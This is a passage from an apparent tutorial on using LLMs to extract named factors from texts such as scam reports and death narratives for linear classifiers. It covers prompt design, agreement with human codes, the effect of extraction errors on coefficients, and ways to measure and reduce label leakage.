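| LLM's list, no debates shown | 16 | 61.3% |
| LLM's list after reading 1,504 replies at once | 42 | 59.9% |
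| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |
| Direct LLM judgment | – | 56.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points either way, so most of these differences could be noise. The 16 reliable factors beat a simple word count by about three points and the generic list by less than one. On this task, the search produced a list that was more specific and less repetitive, but not clearly more accurate.

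The factors are still informative about persuasion. The successful reply scored higher on "concrete illustration" in 60% of pairs, and about as often on "qualified rebuttal" (narrowing a claim or noting exceptions). A confrontational tone made no detectable difference. Longer replies have more room for examples and qualifications, so these factors may partly measure length.

### What makes a good factor

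Whatever its source, each factor should pass five tests. The examples below are for the consumer agency that sorts reports of suspected scams.

| Test | Bad wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the text alone | Was the caller really from the bank? | Does the report say that the bank confirmed the call was genuine? |
| One property at a time | Did the caller demand secrecy and immediate payment? | Did the caller ask the writer to keep the call secret? |
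| Not a restatement of the label | Does this look like a scam? | Did the caller ask for payment by gift card? |
| Distinct from the other factors | Did the caller rush the writer? (when the list already asks about a deadline) | Did the caller threaten arrest? |
| Lawful to use | Does the writer seem to be foreign? | Does the report say how the writer paid? |

**A factor should be answerable from the text alone.** One of the fake news factors in Ludan and colleagues' experiments was "fact checking", which GPT-4 tried to judge without outside sources. GPT-4's answers matched those of human readers 55% of the time for the median fake news factor, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews. The permitted answers also have to cover texts that don't mention the subject. For example, their repair prompt includes the question "Is the product available?", with only "available" and "unavailable" as answers.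 The repaired question is about what the review says about availability, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" are added to the answers.

**Each factor should describe one property.** If a factor combines secrecy and immediate payment, nobody can tell which of the two its coefficient reflects, and it is unclear how the extractor should answer when only one is present. Arnaudo and colleagues tell the LLM not to join properties with "and", a slash or a comma.

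**A factor should not restate the label.** One check is whether a reader could answer the factor's question without first deciding the case. A caseworker can look for a gift card request without forming a view on fraud, but "does this look like a scam?" asks the LLM to judge the case directly, and the classifier then gives that judgment a coefficient. Searches tend to select such factors because they predict well. Ludan and colleagues ran their search five times on restaurant reviews, and the two most accurate models both contained factors that restated the star rating, such as "overall restaurant quality". Choosing among runs by accuracy alone may therefore select the model that explains least.

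**A good factor is distinct from the others.** Near-duplicates make the list longer, and the classifier divides weight between them unpredictably, as with the overlapping symptoms in the depression model.

Whether a factor is lawful to use depends on the country and the decision. In American consumer credit, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex or marital status, among other grounds. A neutral question can reveal the same information, since spelling mistakes may indicate national origin. A search that rewards only prediction doesn't screen out such questions, so a person who knows the law has to read the list. Asking why a forbidden factor seemed useful can help. If investigators struggle to confirm reports in poor English because details are missing, the agency can ask about the details instead.

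### What searching costs

Each time a search uses labels to accept or reject a factor, it may accept a useless one by luck. If a search tries 30 useless factors and each has a 5% chance of raising the score enough to pass, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. The score on the texts used for these decisions, often called *validation data*, will then overestimate the classifier's performance.

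Small datasets make this worse. When Ludan and colleagues trained three models on only 50 restaurant reviews each, performance on new reviews improved up to about five factors and then declined. One model added "menu misrepresentation", a factor that none of the five runs with 250 reviews had produced. Their method is especially prone to the problem because it proposes, fits and accepts factors using the same training texts. Feng and colleagues' random splits avoid this reuse within each decision, but over a whole run most labels will have served both to suggest factors and to judge them. A reliable estimate of either method's accuracy therefore requires test texts that the search never used. An expert who rewords questions after checking the test score also needs new test texts.

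A search can also find factors that predict the label but that no expert would defend. In one of Ludan and colleagues' tasks, which was to predict whether one sentence follows from another, the search found "hypothesis truthfulness". This factor concerns only the second sentence and has nothing to do with whether it follows from the first. It helped because of a known quirk in how people had written the dataset. Similarly, reports to the consumer agency that include a police reference number might be confirmed as fraud more often simply because the police have already gathered the evidence. Giving those reports priority would send investigators to the cases that need them least.

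A named factor is easy to spot and remove. Feng and colleagues built models that predict hospital readmission for heart failure patients, and had the factors rated from 1 to 3 by four clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each one. Factors from the Bayesian search averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. Adding the search's factors to the hospital's existing model raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64, although with 500 test patients the margin of error was about 0.06. The clinicians also found some of the factors useful in their own right, such as whether the notes mention a scheduled follow-up appointment, which the hospital can act on.

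### Features from inside a language model

Factors can also come from an LLM's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network trained to approximate these numbers as accurately as possible by combining a few patterns from a large set. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and a linear model can use its strength in a text like any other factor value.

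In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on LLMs that could also be used directly as classifiers. They trained each autoencoder together with a small classifier that imitates the LLM's predictions, to gather the task-relevant features in one place. In news articles, they found features that they named "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". The method needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences but no list of questions.

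The names of autoencoder features are less reliable than those of ordinary factors because they are chosen after the feature has been learned. A question such as "did the caller ask for gift cards?" defines a correct answer before anyone measures it. For an autoencoder feature, a person or another LLM reads the texts that activate it most strongly and suggests a name, which may fit those texts but be wrong for texts that activate it more weakly.

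To check a feature's name, we ask whether the concept is present when the feature is active (precision) and whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present (recall). Le Bail and colleagues focus on precision, because measuring recall requires texts with known answers, which are not available for arbitrary concepts. One of their measures is how similar the sentences that activate a feature are to each other. High similarity suggests that the sentences share something, but not that the name describes it. If the feature "Tech-Corporations" is zero for an article about Microsoft, a reader can see that something is wrong but cannot work out what the value should have been.

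## Extracting the factors and checking them against human codes

Once the consumer agency has its list of factors, the extractor has to answer every question about every report. How the agency asks them affects both the cost and the answers. The linear model doesn't check the values it receives, so someone has to compare them with a person's reading of the same reports.

### One question at a time or the whole list

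Researchers can ask an LLM each question in a fresh prompt, ask the questions one after another in a single conversation, or ask them all at once. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to LLMs, offers all three options. Fresh prompts take the most computation, because the LLM has to process the report again for every question.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, measured how much accuracy LLMs lose when one prompt asks for several variables, which is cheaper than asking for each separately. They had eight LLMs code 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded. For every model except GPT-5-nano, accuracy with up to ten variables in a prompt stayed within 2.2 percentage points of accuracy with one. With 25 variables, those seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. A four-variable prompt padded with background text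 to the length of the longest prompt did as well as the unpadded one, so prompt length was not the cause. Putting 25 tweets in each prompt as well would cut the bill for coding 100,000 tweets on four variables from about $337 to under $50. But tweets are short, so the results may not carry over to a three-page complaint.

Asking for all the factors in one prompt can raise accuracy. In *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini labeled Reddit comments for five moral themes. Asking for all five together, rather than separately, raised the F1 score from 0.21 to 0.43 for "authority" and from 0.14 to 0.38 for "sanctity". Separate prompts improved by a similar amount when they included the LLM's answers for the other four themes, so the model seems to use its answers on some themes to label the others.

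That has drawbacks as well as benefits for a linear model, because each factor's value then partly reflects the other factors, which makes its coefficient harder to interpret. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of anchoring, where one answer biases the next towards it, and recommends separate prompts when cost is no concern. An agency that can't afford separate prompts could ask about ten factors at a time, after checking on a sample that the two methods give much the same answers.

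### Scales and probabilities

Yes/no answers suit events, such as a payment, but matters of degree, such as how frightened the writer sounds, need a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10, the scale Lee and colleagues used in their depression study. The order of the scales varied by task, and 0–10 had the highest agreement for rating chatbot answers.

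Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that LLM ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on scales of 0–1 and 0–100 than on 1–7. They did not test 0–5. On a scale from −3 to 3, LLMs overrated toxicity, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

A linear model can correct some of these errors. If the extractor rates every report half a point too high, fitting the model adjusts the intercept and the predictions stay the same. Using the scale consistently across reports matters more. In *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts*, Angel and Ferraro (2025) had the LLM describe each point on a ten-point scale once, then reused those descriptions for every text. Logistic regressions on these ratings classified texts better than regressions on a plain rating from 1 to 10. Part of the gain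 may come from using three ratings per text instead of one.

The extractor's probabilities give even finer values. If the extractor puts 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on 4, its most likely answer is 3 but the average is 3.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used LLMs to pick the better of two chatbot responses in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, and the average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Some of the gain came from breaking ties. Asking the LLM to reason first made its probabilities more concentrated on one answer and usually lowered accuracy when the LLM was giving scores.

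Some providers don't supply these probabilities, which are also harder to check than yes-or-no answers. A caseworker can compare a "yes" with the report but can't tell whether 0.73 should have been 0.61.

### "Not stated" and quotations as evidence

A report that doesn't mention a payment is different from one that says the writer refused to pay. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested how much this difference matters, using 1,200 synthetic emergency-room notes and six standard risk calculators. An LLM marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then worked out which risk categories were still possible and queried a simulated doctor only for facts that could change the category. This method put 99.4% of patients in the right category. Treating missing findings as normal lowered the figure to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category.

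Much of that advantage came from being able to ask the doctor, which isn't possible when classifying old reports. The classifier can still have two columns for each factor, one for "stated yes" and one for "stated no", with "not stated" as the baseline. The fitted model then weights a factor that the report doesn't mention differently from one that it says is absent.

The extra category, "not documented", is less reliable, however. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested three phrasings of the same 17 questions on hospital discharge summaries. Of the disagreements between phrasings, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Recording all three values still makes sense, because code can merge two of them later, and the agency can keep "no" separate where a denial is informative. For example, a bank's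 denial that it called the writer is strong evidence of fraud, while a report that doesn't mention the bank is little evidence either way.

If the extractor has to quote the words that support its answer, a simple text search can confirm that they are in the report. Vera Zúñiga's code changed an answer to "unknown" if its quotation had no exact match. The system in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which reads case reports about a type of cancer, sends a rejected answer back to the LLM with the error message, for up to three attempts. If none succeeds, it logs a failure, so that a technical fault isn't mistaken for missing information.

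The check is useful because LLMs misquote. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o mini copied only 11% of its evidence exactly. Newer models do better. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 6% to 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations had no close match in the source, or about 1% when its readings of tables and figures are excluded. That test was looser because it accepted near matches. Even an exact quotation may not support the answer, and the check can't catch a threat that the extractor overlooked, because an answer of "not stated" comes with no quotation.

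### Repeated runs

Fang and colleagues recommend asking for several answers per text and taking the majority or the average. This multiplies the cost and removes only errors that vary from run to run. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that a majority vote over ten rewordings of a prompt made labels much more consistent but not necessarily more correct. For example, if an LLM labels every stern phone call a threat, it will do so with all ten wordings, and the vote will not correct the error.

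Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), repeated runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro disagreed even at a temperature of zero. Combining different models looks like a better use of money. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%.

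### Building a set of reference codes

Each factor needs its own check, because a classifier can predict the final label accurately even when its factors are wrong. For example, a factor called "threat of arrest" might predict fraud well because the extractor is responding to long, frightened reports.

The agency has two trained people code a random sample of reports, using the same written definitions that the extractor gets. They work separately, without seeing the extractor's answers or the outcome of the investigation, since someone who knows that a case was fraud may read a threat into an ambiguous sentence. The agency first compares the two people's answers. If they often disagree on a question, it needs rewriting. Otherwise they settle their differences, and the agreed values become the *reference codes* for judging the extractor.

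Agreement between human coders also gives a realistic standard for judging an LLM's codes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes/no coding tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs, and all three also coded the texts themselves. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The LLMs also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided the humans, and a clearer codebook improved agreement among humans and LLMs alike. An agency could therefore run two LLMs and have people review the reports that the models code differently, in addition to the random sample.

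If several people have coded the sample, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers another measure, the probability that the LLM's codes are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen person.

Average agreement across all factors can hide low agreement on some of them. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), LLMs matched the human answer about 10% of the time on one checklist question and nearly always on others. The researchers used the low scores to decide which questions to revise.

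### Why 95% agreement can mean very little

Suppose the agency checks 400 reports for a rare factor, "the caller threatened arrest". The reference codes say yes for 20 of them.

| | Reference: yes | Reference: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor: yes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Extractor: no | 16 | 376 | 392 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The extractor agrees with the reference codes on 380 of the 400 reports (95%), the same rate that a program would get by always answering "no".

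*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the extractor finds, here 4 of 20, or 20%. *Specificity* is the share of reports without the factor that it correctly marks "no", here 376 of 380, or 99%. The extractor rarely marks a threat that isn't there, but it misses four out of five real ones, and those misses will also distort the factor's coefficient.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects raw agreement for chance:

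$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random but kept their own overall rates of "yes" and "no". The human coders answer "yes" 5% of the time and the extractor 2%, so $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.932$. Kappa is then $(0.95 - 0.932)/(1 - 0.932)$, or about 0.26. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that always answers "no". *Krippendorff's alpha*, which Nakamura and colleagues used, is a related measure that works for more than two coders.

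With only 20 real cases, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 8% to 42%. Kappa is also unstable for rare factors, and Murin's summary figures exclude any factor with fewer than ten "yes" answers. The agency can get more positive cases by searching the reports for words such as "arrest" and "warrant" and coding the matches as well. It then has to weight the results to correct for this selection, and a keyword search will still miss threats in unusual wording.

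### Warning signs in the table of factors

Some problems are visible before anyone codes a report. For example, a factor that has almost the same value in every text, like self-focused language in the depression study, gives the model very little information.

If a factor is nearly always "not stated", the extractor may be working properly on texts that lack the information. Of the 584 real case reports that Vera Zúñiga's system read, only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category, and for one heart-risk score only 13% did. Rewording the prompt won't help in that situation, so the agency would do better to add the question to its complaint form.

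Errors that differ between groups of writers are harder to see. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gave 19 LLMs the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. All 19 showed gaps by dialect, with the vernacular versions rated less professional, less educated, angrier and more toxic. These ratings were subjective, and a question about gift cards may be less vulnerable. But LLMs could also misunderstand the dialect more often, since *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that they answered exam questions less accurately when the questions were in African American English.

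The agency should compute sensitivity and specificity separately for each group it can identify, with enough reports from each to estimate both. If the extractor finds 90% of threats in one group's reports and 60% in another's, the second group's fraud scores will be too low. Human coders may have the same biases as the LLM, and comparing their codes with its output won't reveal those biases. The agency can also test the extractor without human codes by rewriting some reports in another dialect and checking whether the extracted factors change.

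### Circumstances of violent deaths

The US National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) collects narratives from coroners, medical examiners and police. Since 2003, trained staff have coded more than 60 circumstances from them, such as an eviction or a problem at work. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) tests LLMs on suicide cases, using 25 circumstances chosen because a keyword search can't settle them. Each prompt asks about one circumstance and requires a quotation before the yes/no answer. The study tests only extraction and doesn't fit a linear model to the answers.

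One version of the prompt gave only the circumstance's name, and the other added the definition, rules and examples from the official coding manual. The scores below are F1 scores for GPT-5.2 and for RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the registry's human codes.

| Circumstance | Positive training examples | GPT-5.2, name only | GPT-5.2, full guidelines | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
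|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household substance abuse | 18 | 0.309 | 0.812 | – |
| Caregiver burden | 322 | 0.954 | 0.901 | 0.496 |
| Other addiction | 1,368 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.726 |
| Depressed mood | 61,249 | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.839 |
| Average of all circumstances tested | | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.800 |

The guidelines helped most where the official definition differs from the ordinary meaning. "Household substance abuse" applies only when the victim is a child and someone else in the home uses the substance. Given only the factor's name, GPT-5.2 tended to code the factor as present at any mention of drugs or alcohol. The guidelines made the results worse for caregiver burden, probably because the LLM rejected real cases that didn't resemble the examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw a similar shift when LLMs marked exam answers, where longer prompts made them stricter but barely changed their overall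 accuracy.

Martin and colleagues chose between the two prompts with a rule that scores how confusing the manual's "do not code" examples are. This raised the average to 0.893, close to the 0.897 they would have got by picking the better prompt for each circumstance in hindsight. An agency with reference codes can instead try both prompts for each factor, then confirm its choices on new texts.

These scores come from test sets with 100 positive and 100 negative narratives per circumstance, which makes rare circumstances look easier to extract than they are. In the full data, human coders marked caregiver burden in about 0.17% of narratives. An F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test could mean 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 narratives, such an extractor would find about 160 of the 168 real cases and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 others, so about 3% of its "yes" answers would be correct.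 Even with 99% specificity, only about 14% would be correct. The name-only prompt also included an instruction to answer "yes" when in doubt, which does little harm on a balanced test but a great deal when almost every correct answer is "no".

Some of the apparent false alarms would be real cases, though, because the human codes contain mistakes. In one narrative coded as an eviction, the man had lost his girlfriend and been to jail, but nothing suggested that he had lost his home. All five model set-ups correctly answered "no". The LLMs also made mistakes, such as counting it as an argument when a boyfriend "confronted" a woman about getting help for her addiction. Other narratives had no clear answer. For example, the models disagreed on whether a man's apology for not being there for his baby counted as caregiver burden.

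## What extraction errors and label leakage do to the model

The extractor's mistakes distort the linear model's coefficients. Mistakes unrelated to the outcome usually make a factor look less important than it is. But if the extractor guesses the outcome and the guess affects the value it records for a factor, that factor can look more important than it is.

### Random errors shrink a coefficient

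Suppose the consumer agency has 1,000 old reports and one factor, "the caller told the writer to keep the call secret". Investigators confirmed fraud in 250 of the 500 reports that describe such a request and in 50 of the 500 that don't. The odds of fraud are therefore 250 to 250 with the factor and 50 to 450 without it, so the odds ratio is (250/250) / (50/450) = 9.

Now suppose the extractor gets 10% of its answers wrong at random. Among the confirmed frauds, it marks "yes" for 225 of the 250 reports that have the factor and 5 of the 50 that don't, 230 in all. Among the other reports, it marks "yes" for 225 of the 250 that have the factor and 45 of the 450 that don't, 270 in all. The odds ratio falls to (230 × 430) / (270 × 70), or about 5.2.

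| Extractor | Yes, fraud | Yes, no fraud | No, fraud | No, no fraud | Odds ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 250 | 250 | 50 | 450 | 9.0 | 2.20 |
| 10% flipped at random | 230 | 270 | 70 | 430 | 5.2 | 1.65 |
| 20 outcomes guessed | 270 | 250 | 30 | 450 | 16.2 | 2.79 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. It happens because each group now contains some reports that belong in the other, so the two groups look more alike than they are. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that more data doesn't correct it. With 1,000 reports, the 95% confidence interval around 5.2 runs from about 3.8 to 7.1, which already excludes the true value. With 100,000 reports, the interval would narrow to about 5.1 to 5.4, making the agency more confident in a wrong estimate.

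### Errors in one factor move weight to another

Suppose the agency adds a second factor, "the caller set a deadline". It appears in 80% of the reports that mention secrecy and 20% of the rest, but the deadline is unrelated to fraud once we know whether the caller asked for secrecy. With perfect extraction, a logistic regression on both factors gives secrecy an odds ratio of 9 and the deadline an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

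If the extractor then flips 10% of the secrecy answers and gets every deadline right, the odds ratios become 4.0 for secrecy and 1.8 for deadlines. When the extractor misses a request for secrecy, a deadline is a clue that there was one, so the regression gives the deadline some of the weight that belongs to secrecy. A reader of the coefficients would conclude that deadlines are a warning sign in their own right. Checking the deadline answers would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

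Errors can also occur together, for instance when a confusing report leads the extractor to misread several factors. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) simulated this for a survival model, which predicts the time until an event happens. Four extracted factors shared a source of error. One coefficient shrank by 19% and another by about half, a third was off by 35% of its size, and the fourth barely changed. So we can't assume that errors shrink every coefficient by the same proportion.

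### Guessing the outcome inflates a coefficient

The extractor never receives the label, but it reads the whole report and may be able to infer it. Suppose the extractor makes no random errors, but wrongly answers "yes" for 20 of the 50 frauds without a request for secrecy because their reports sound like scams. The odds ratio rises to (270 × 450) / (250 × 30) = 16.2.

This is *label leakage*: a factor's value contains information about the outcome that the factor's definition doesn't include. The usual checks can miss it. The leaking extractor agrees with the true values on 98% of reports, compared with 90% for the one that makes random errors. Its answers also predict fraud better than the true values do, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.74. (Random errors lower it to 0.69.)

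The extra accuracy may be real, because the LLM could guess equally well on new reports. But the coefficient on secrecy also includes the effect of whatever else made those 20 reports sound like scams.

### How the outcome gets into a factor

One route is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression colours the ratings of separate qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so Sunkavalli removed the part of each score that overall quality explained and correlated what was left. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the LLMs.

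Human raters show halo too. On two sets of English essays that trained people had also scored, no LLM showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the result depends heavily on how the statistic is calibrated. Still, an agency can't assume its reference codes are free of halo. If coders answer every question about a report in one sitting, their errors may resemble the extractor's.

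Halo becomes label leakage when the overall impression predicts the outcome, as "this sounds like a scam" does. Halo can also make an extractor look better than it is. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of writing by language learners, LLMs' overall scores correlated strongly with human scores for particular aspects of the writing, sometimes more strongly than the LLMs' scores for those aspects did. The correlations between Lee and colleagues' symptom factors and the questionnaire items could likewise reflect one overall impression.

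The LLM's impression may come from outside the text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) added a sentence to a prompt about business models, which said that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business model. The famous names shifted the LLM's answers by 12 to 13 percentage points. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes how LLMs fill gaps from memory. If a text names a famous actor but gives no occupation, the right code is "cannot determine", yet an LLM may answer "actor". That answer is true, but the text doesn't support it, and the error affects only people whose names the LLM recognises. The three LLMs in that study never chose the remembered answer when the text contradicted it, so the risk is mainly with factors that the text doesn't mention. If a scam report names a company that newspapers later exposed, the LLM might similarly mark warning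 signs that the writer never described.

**Text written after the outcome** is a more damaging route, because the extra accuracy disappears when the classifier is used. A caseworker might have added "refund issued, see fraud file" to an old report, but new reports contain no such note. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how often court decisions state the answer that a classifier is supposed to work out. A program that used no AI searched the first 1,500 characters of each decision for the name of a label and, if it found none, guessed the most common label. It identified the form of Dutch decisions correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common form. For the type of French court, the figures were 84% and 33%.

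Some of the leakage came from how the texts were collected. Every Lithuanian decision included a header from the court's web portal that stated the type of case. Removing the header reduced the number of leaking documents from 1,000 to 58.

**Graded scores** can carry more information than yes/no answers. If the extractor's probability for "asked for secrecy" is 0.55 in an innocent report and 0.70 in a suspicious one, both round to "yes", but a linear model that receives the probabilities can use the difference. The graded answers that McInerney and colleagues used to predict death may have leaked in this way. Rounding limits the leakage but doesn't rule it out, since every wrong answer in the invented example is a plain "yes". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier findings that yes/no concepts leak, though less than graded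 ones.

### Measuring leakage

The most direct test is to fit the same classifier twice, on the extracted values and on human codes. If the extracted values predict the label better, they contain something extra. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turned this into a score for concept bottleneck models that classify images:

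1. Rank the factors by how strongly the human codes correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Using only the weakest factor, train one linear classifier on human codes and another on extracted values, and subtract the first F1 score from the second.
3. Repeat with the two weakest factors, then three, until all $k$ are included.
4. Average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and rescale the result so that its maximum is 1.

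$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\,0)$$

Here $\text{gap}_\ell$ is the difference with the $\ell$ weakest factors, and $Z$ is 1 minus the average F1 score from human codes. Starting with the weakest factors makes leakage easier to see, because factors with little real connection to the label should predict it badly.

One system in the study closely resembles the two-stage method. LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that reads images and text, answered yes/no questions about each training picture. A concept bottleneck model then learned from those answers and passed its concepts to a linear classifier. On photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. The system had an F1 score of 0.95, the same as a model trained on human codes, but its leakage score was 0.99, against 0.41 for the other model. LLaVA's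 answers were also often wrong; their precision averaged 0.69 and their recall 0.67. When the task was to identify bird species, the system's leakage score was only 0.02. A plausible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that gender is obvious from a face and may influence every answer about it, whereas a small model is unlikely to recognise 200 species of bird. If so, leakage should be worst where direct LLM judgment is already good.

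Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for factor $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the label, $c_i$ the true value, $\hat c_i$ the extracted value, $I$ the mutual information and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the label. In the invented example, the true secrecy values remove 16.7% of the uncertainty about fraud. The leaking extractor's values remove 22.7%, so its score is 0.06. The values with random errors remove 10.4%, less than the true ones, so that extractor scores zero.

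A second score, interconcept leakage, is based on the same comparison between pairs of factors. It rises when the extracted values predict one another better than the true values do, which a halo effect would cause.

To validate the leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced the extracted values with the true ones and checked whether accuracy fell. A drop means the classifier was relying on something other than the named concepts. In one experiment, two models predicted every concept and every label perfectly. When given the true concept values, one was as accurate as a classifier trained on those values, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The two models' leakage scores differed even though their original accuracy was the same. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

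Random errors can hide leakage from the score. If an extractor guesses some outcomes but also makes many random mistakes, its values may carry no more information in total than the true ones, and the score will be zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much information the extracted values add about the outcome once the true values are known, written $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$. They train one classifier on the true values and another on both sets, then compare the errors. Their tests used mostly synthetic data, and small datasets sometimes gave negative estimates, although the true quantity can't be negative. An agency with reference codes for 400 reports should expect a rough estimate.

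Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage when the list of concepts was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when a linear model had to fit a nonlinear relationship (in 7 of 9). Their extractors learned partly from the labels, so they could learn to encode the missing information in the concepts. Fitting a linear model doesn't change an off-the-shelf LLM, so leakage can't arise this way. But a search that keeps whichever question predicts best can still favour questions whose answers leak.

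### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody annotated "scales", a model restricted to the annotated concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. People won't use an inaccurate model, and its explanation is incomplete anyway, so the paper favours letting the missing information through in a controlled way.

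Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The representation must keep all the information in the input that helps predict the label but is missing from the concepts (sufficiency). The model's information about each concept must also be in the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects that concept (localisation).

In the main example, a strict model that identified birds using only 22 concepts was 47.6% accurate. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed values to carry extra information, was 73.3% accurate. Its training included predicting species with all 22 concepts set to their true values. It predicted the concepts about as accurately as the strict model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points.

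The standard objection is that the explanation leaves out part of what determined the prediction. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts cover this, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

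*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can make predictions worse by any amount, even under the conditions for benign leakage. This is true even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as you like. Training with every concept corrected makes the model safer when users correct all of them, but not reliably when they correct only a few, as busy people do. Adding a training penalty for corrections that make predictions worse reduced the problem substantially.

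The invented example has the same flaw. A caseworker reads one of the 20 frauds, sees no request for secrecy and correctly changes "yes" to "no". This makes the prediction worse, because the probability of fraud drops from 270/520, or 52%, to 30/480, or 6%.

Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case for allowing extra information, but the bird model kept most of it in separate values, whereas a leaking text factor mixes it into a column with a misleading name. An agency that needs the extra accuracy could give the LLM's overall impression its own column. That column's coefficient would show how much of a decision the named factors leave unexplained, although the individual factors could still leak.

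### Preventing leakage

**Separate prompts** reduce halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper LLMs score each competency in its own call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per prompt in its main runs for the same reason. Separate prompts only reduce the halo that comes from answering the questions together. The LLM still reads the whole report in each call, so its overall impression of the report can still influence every score.

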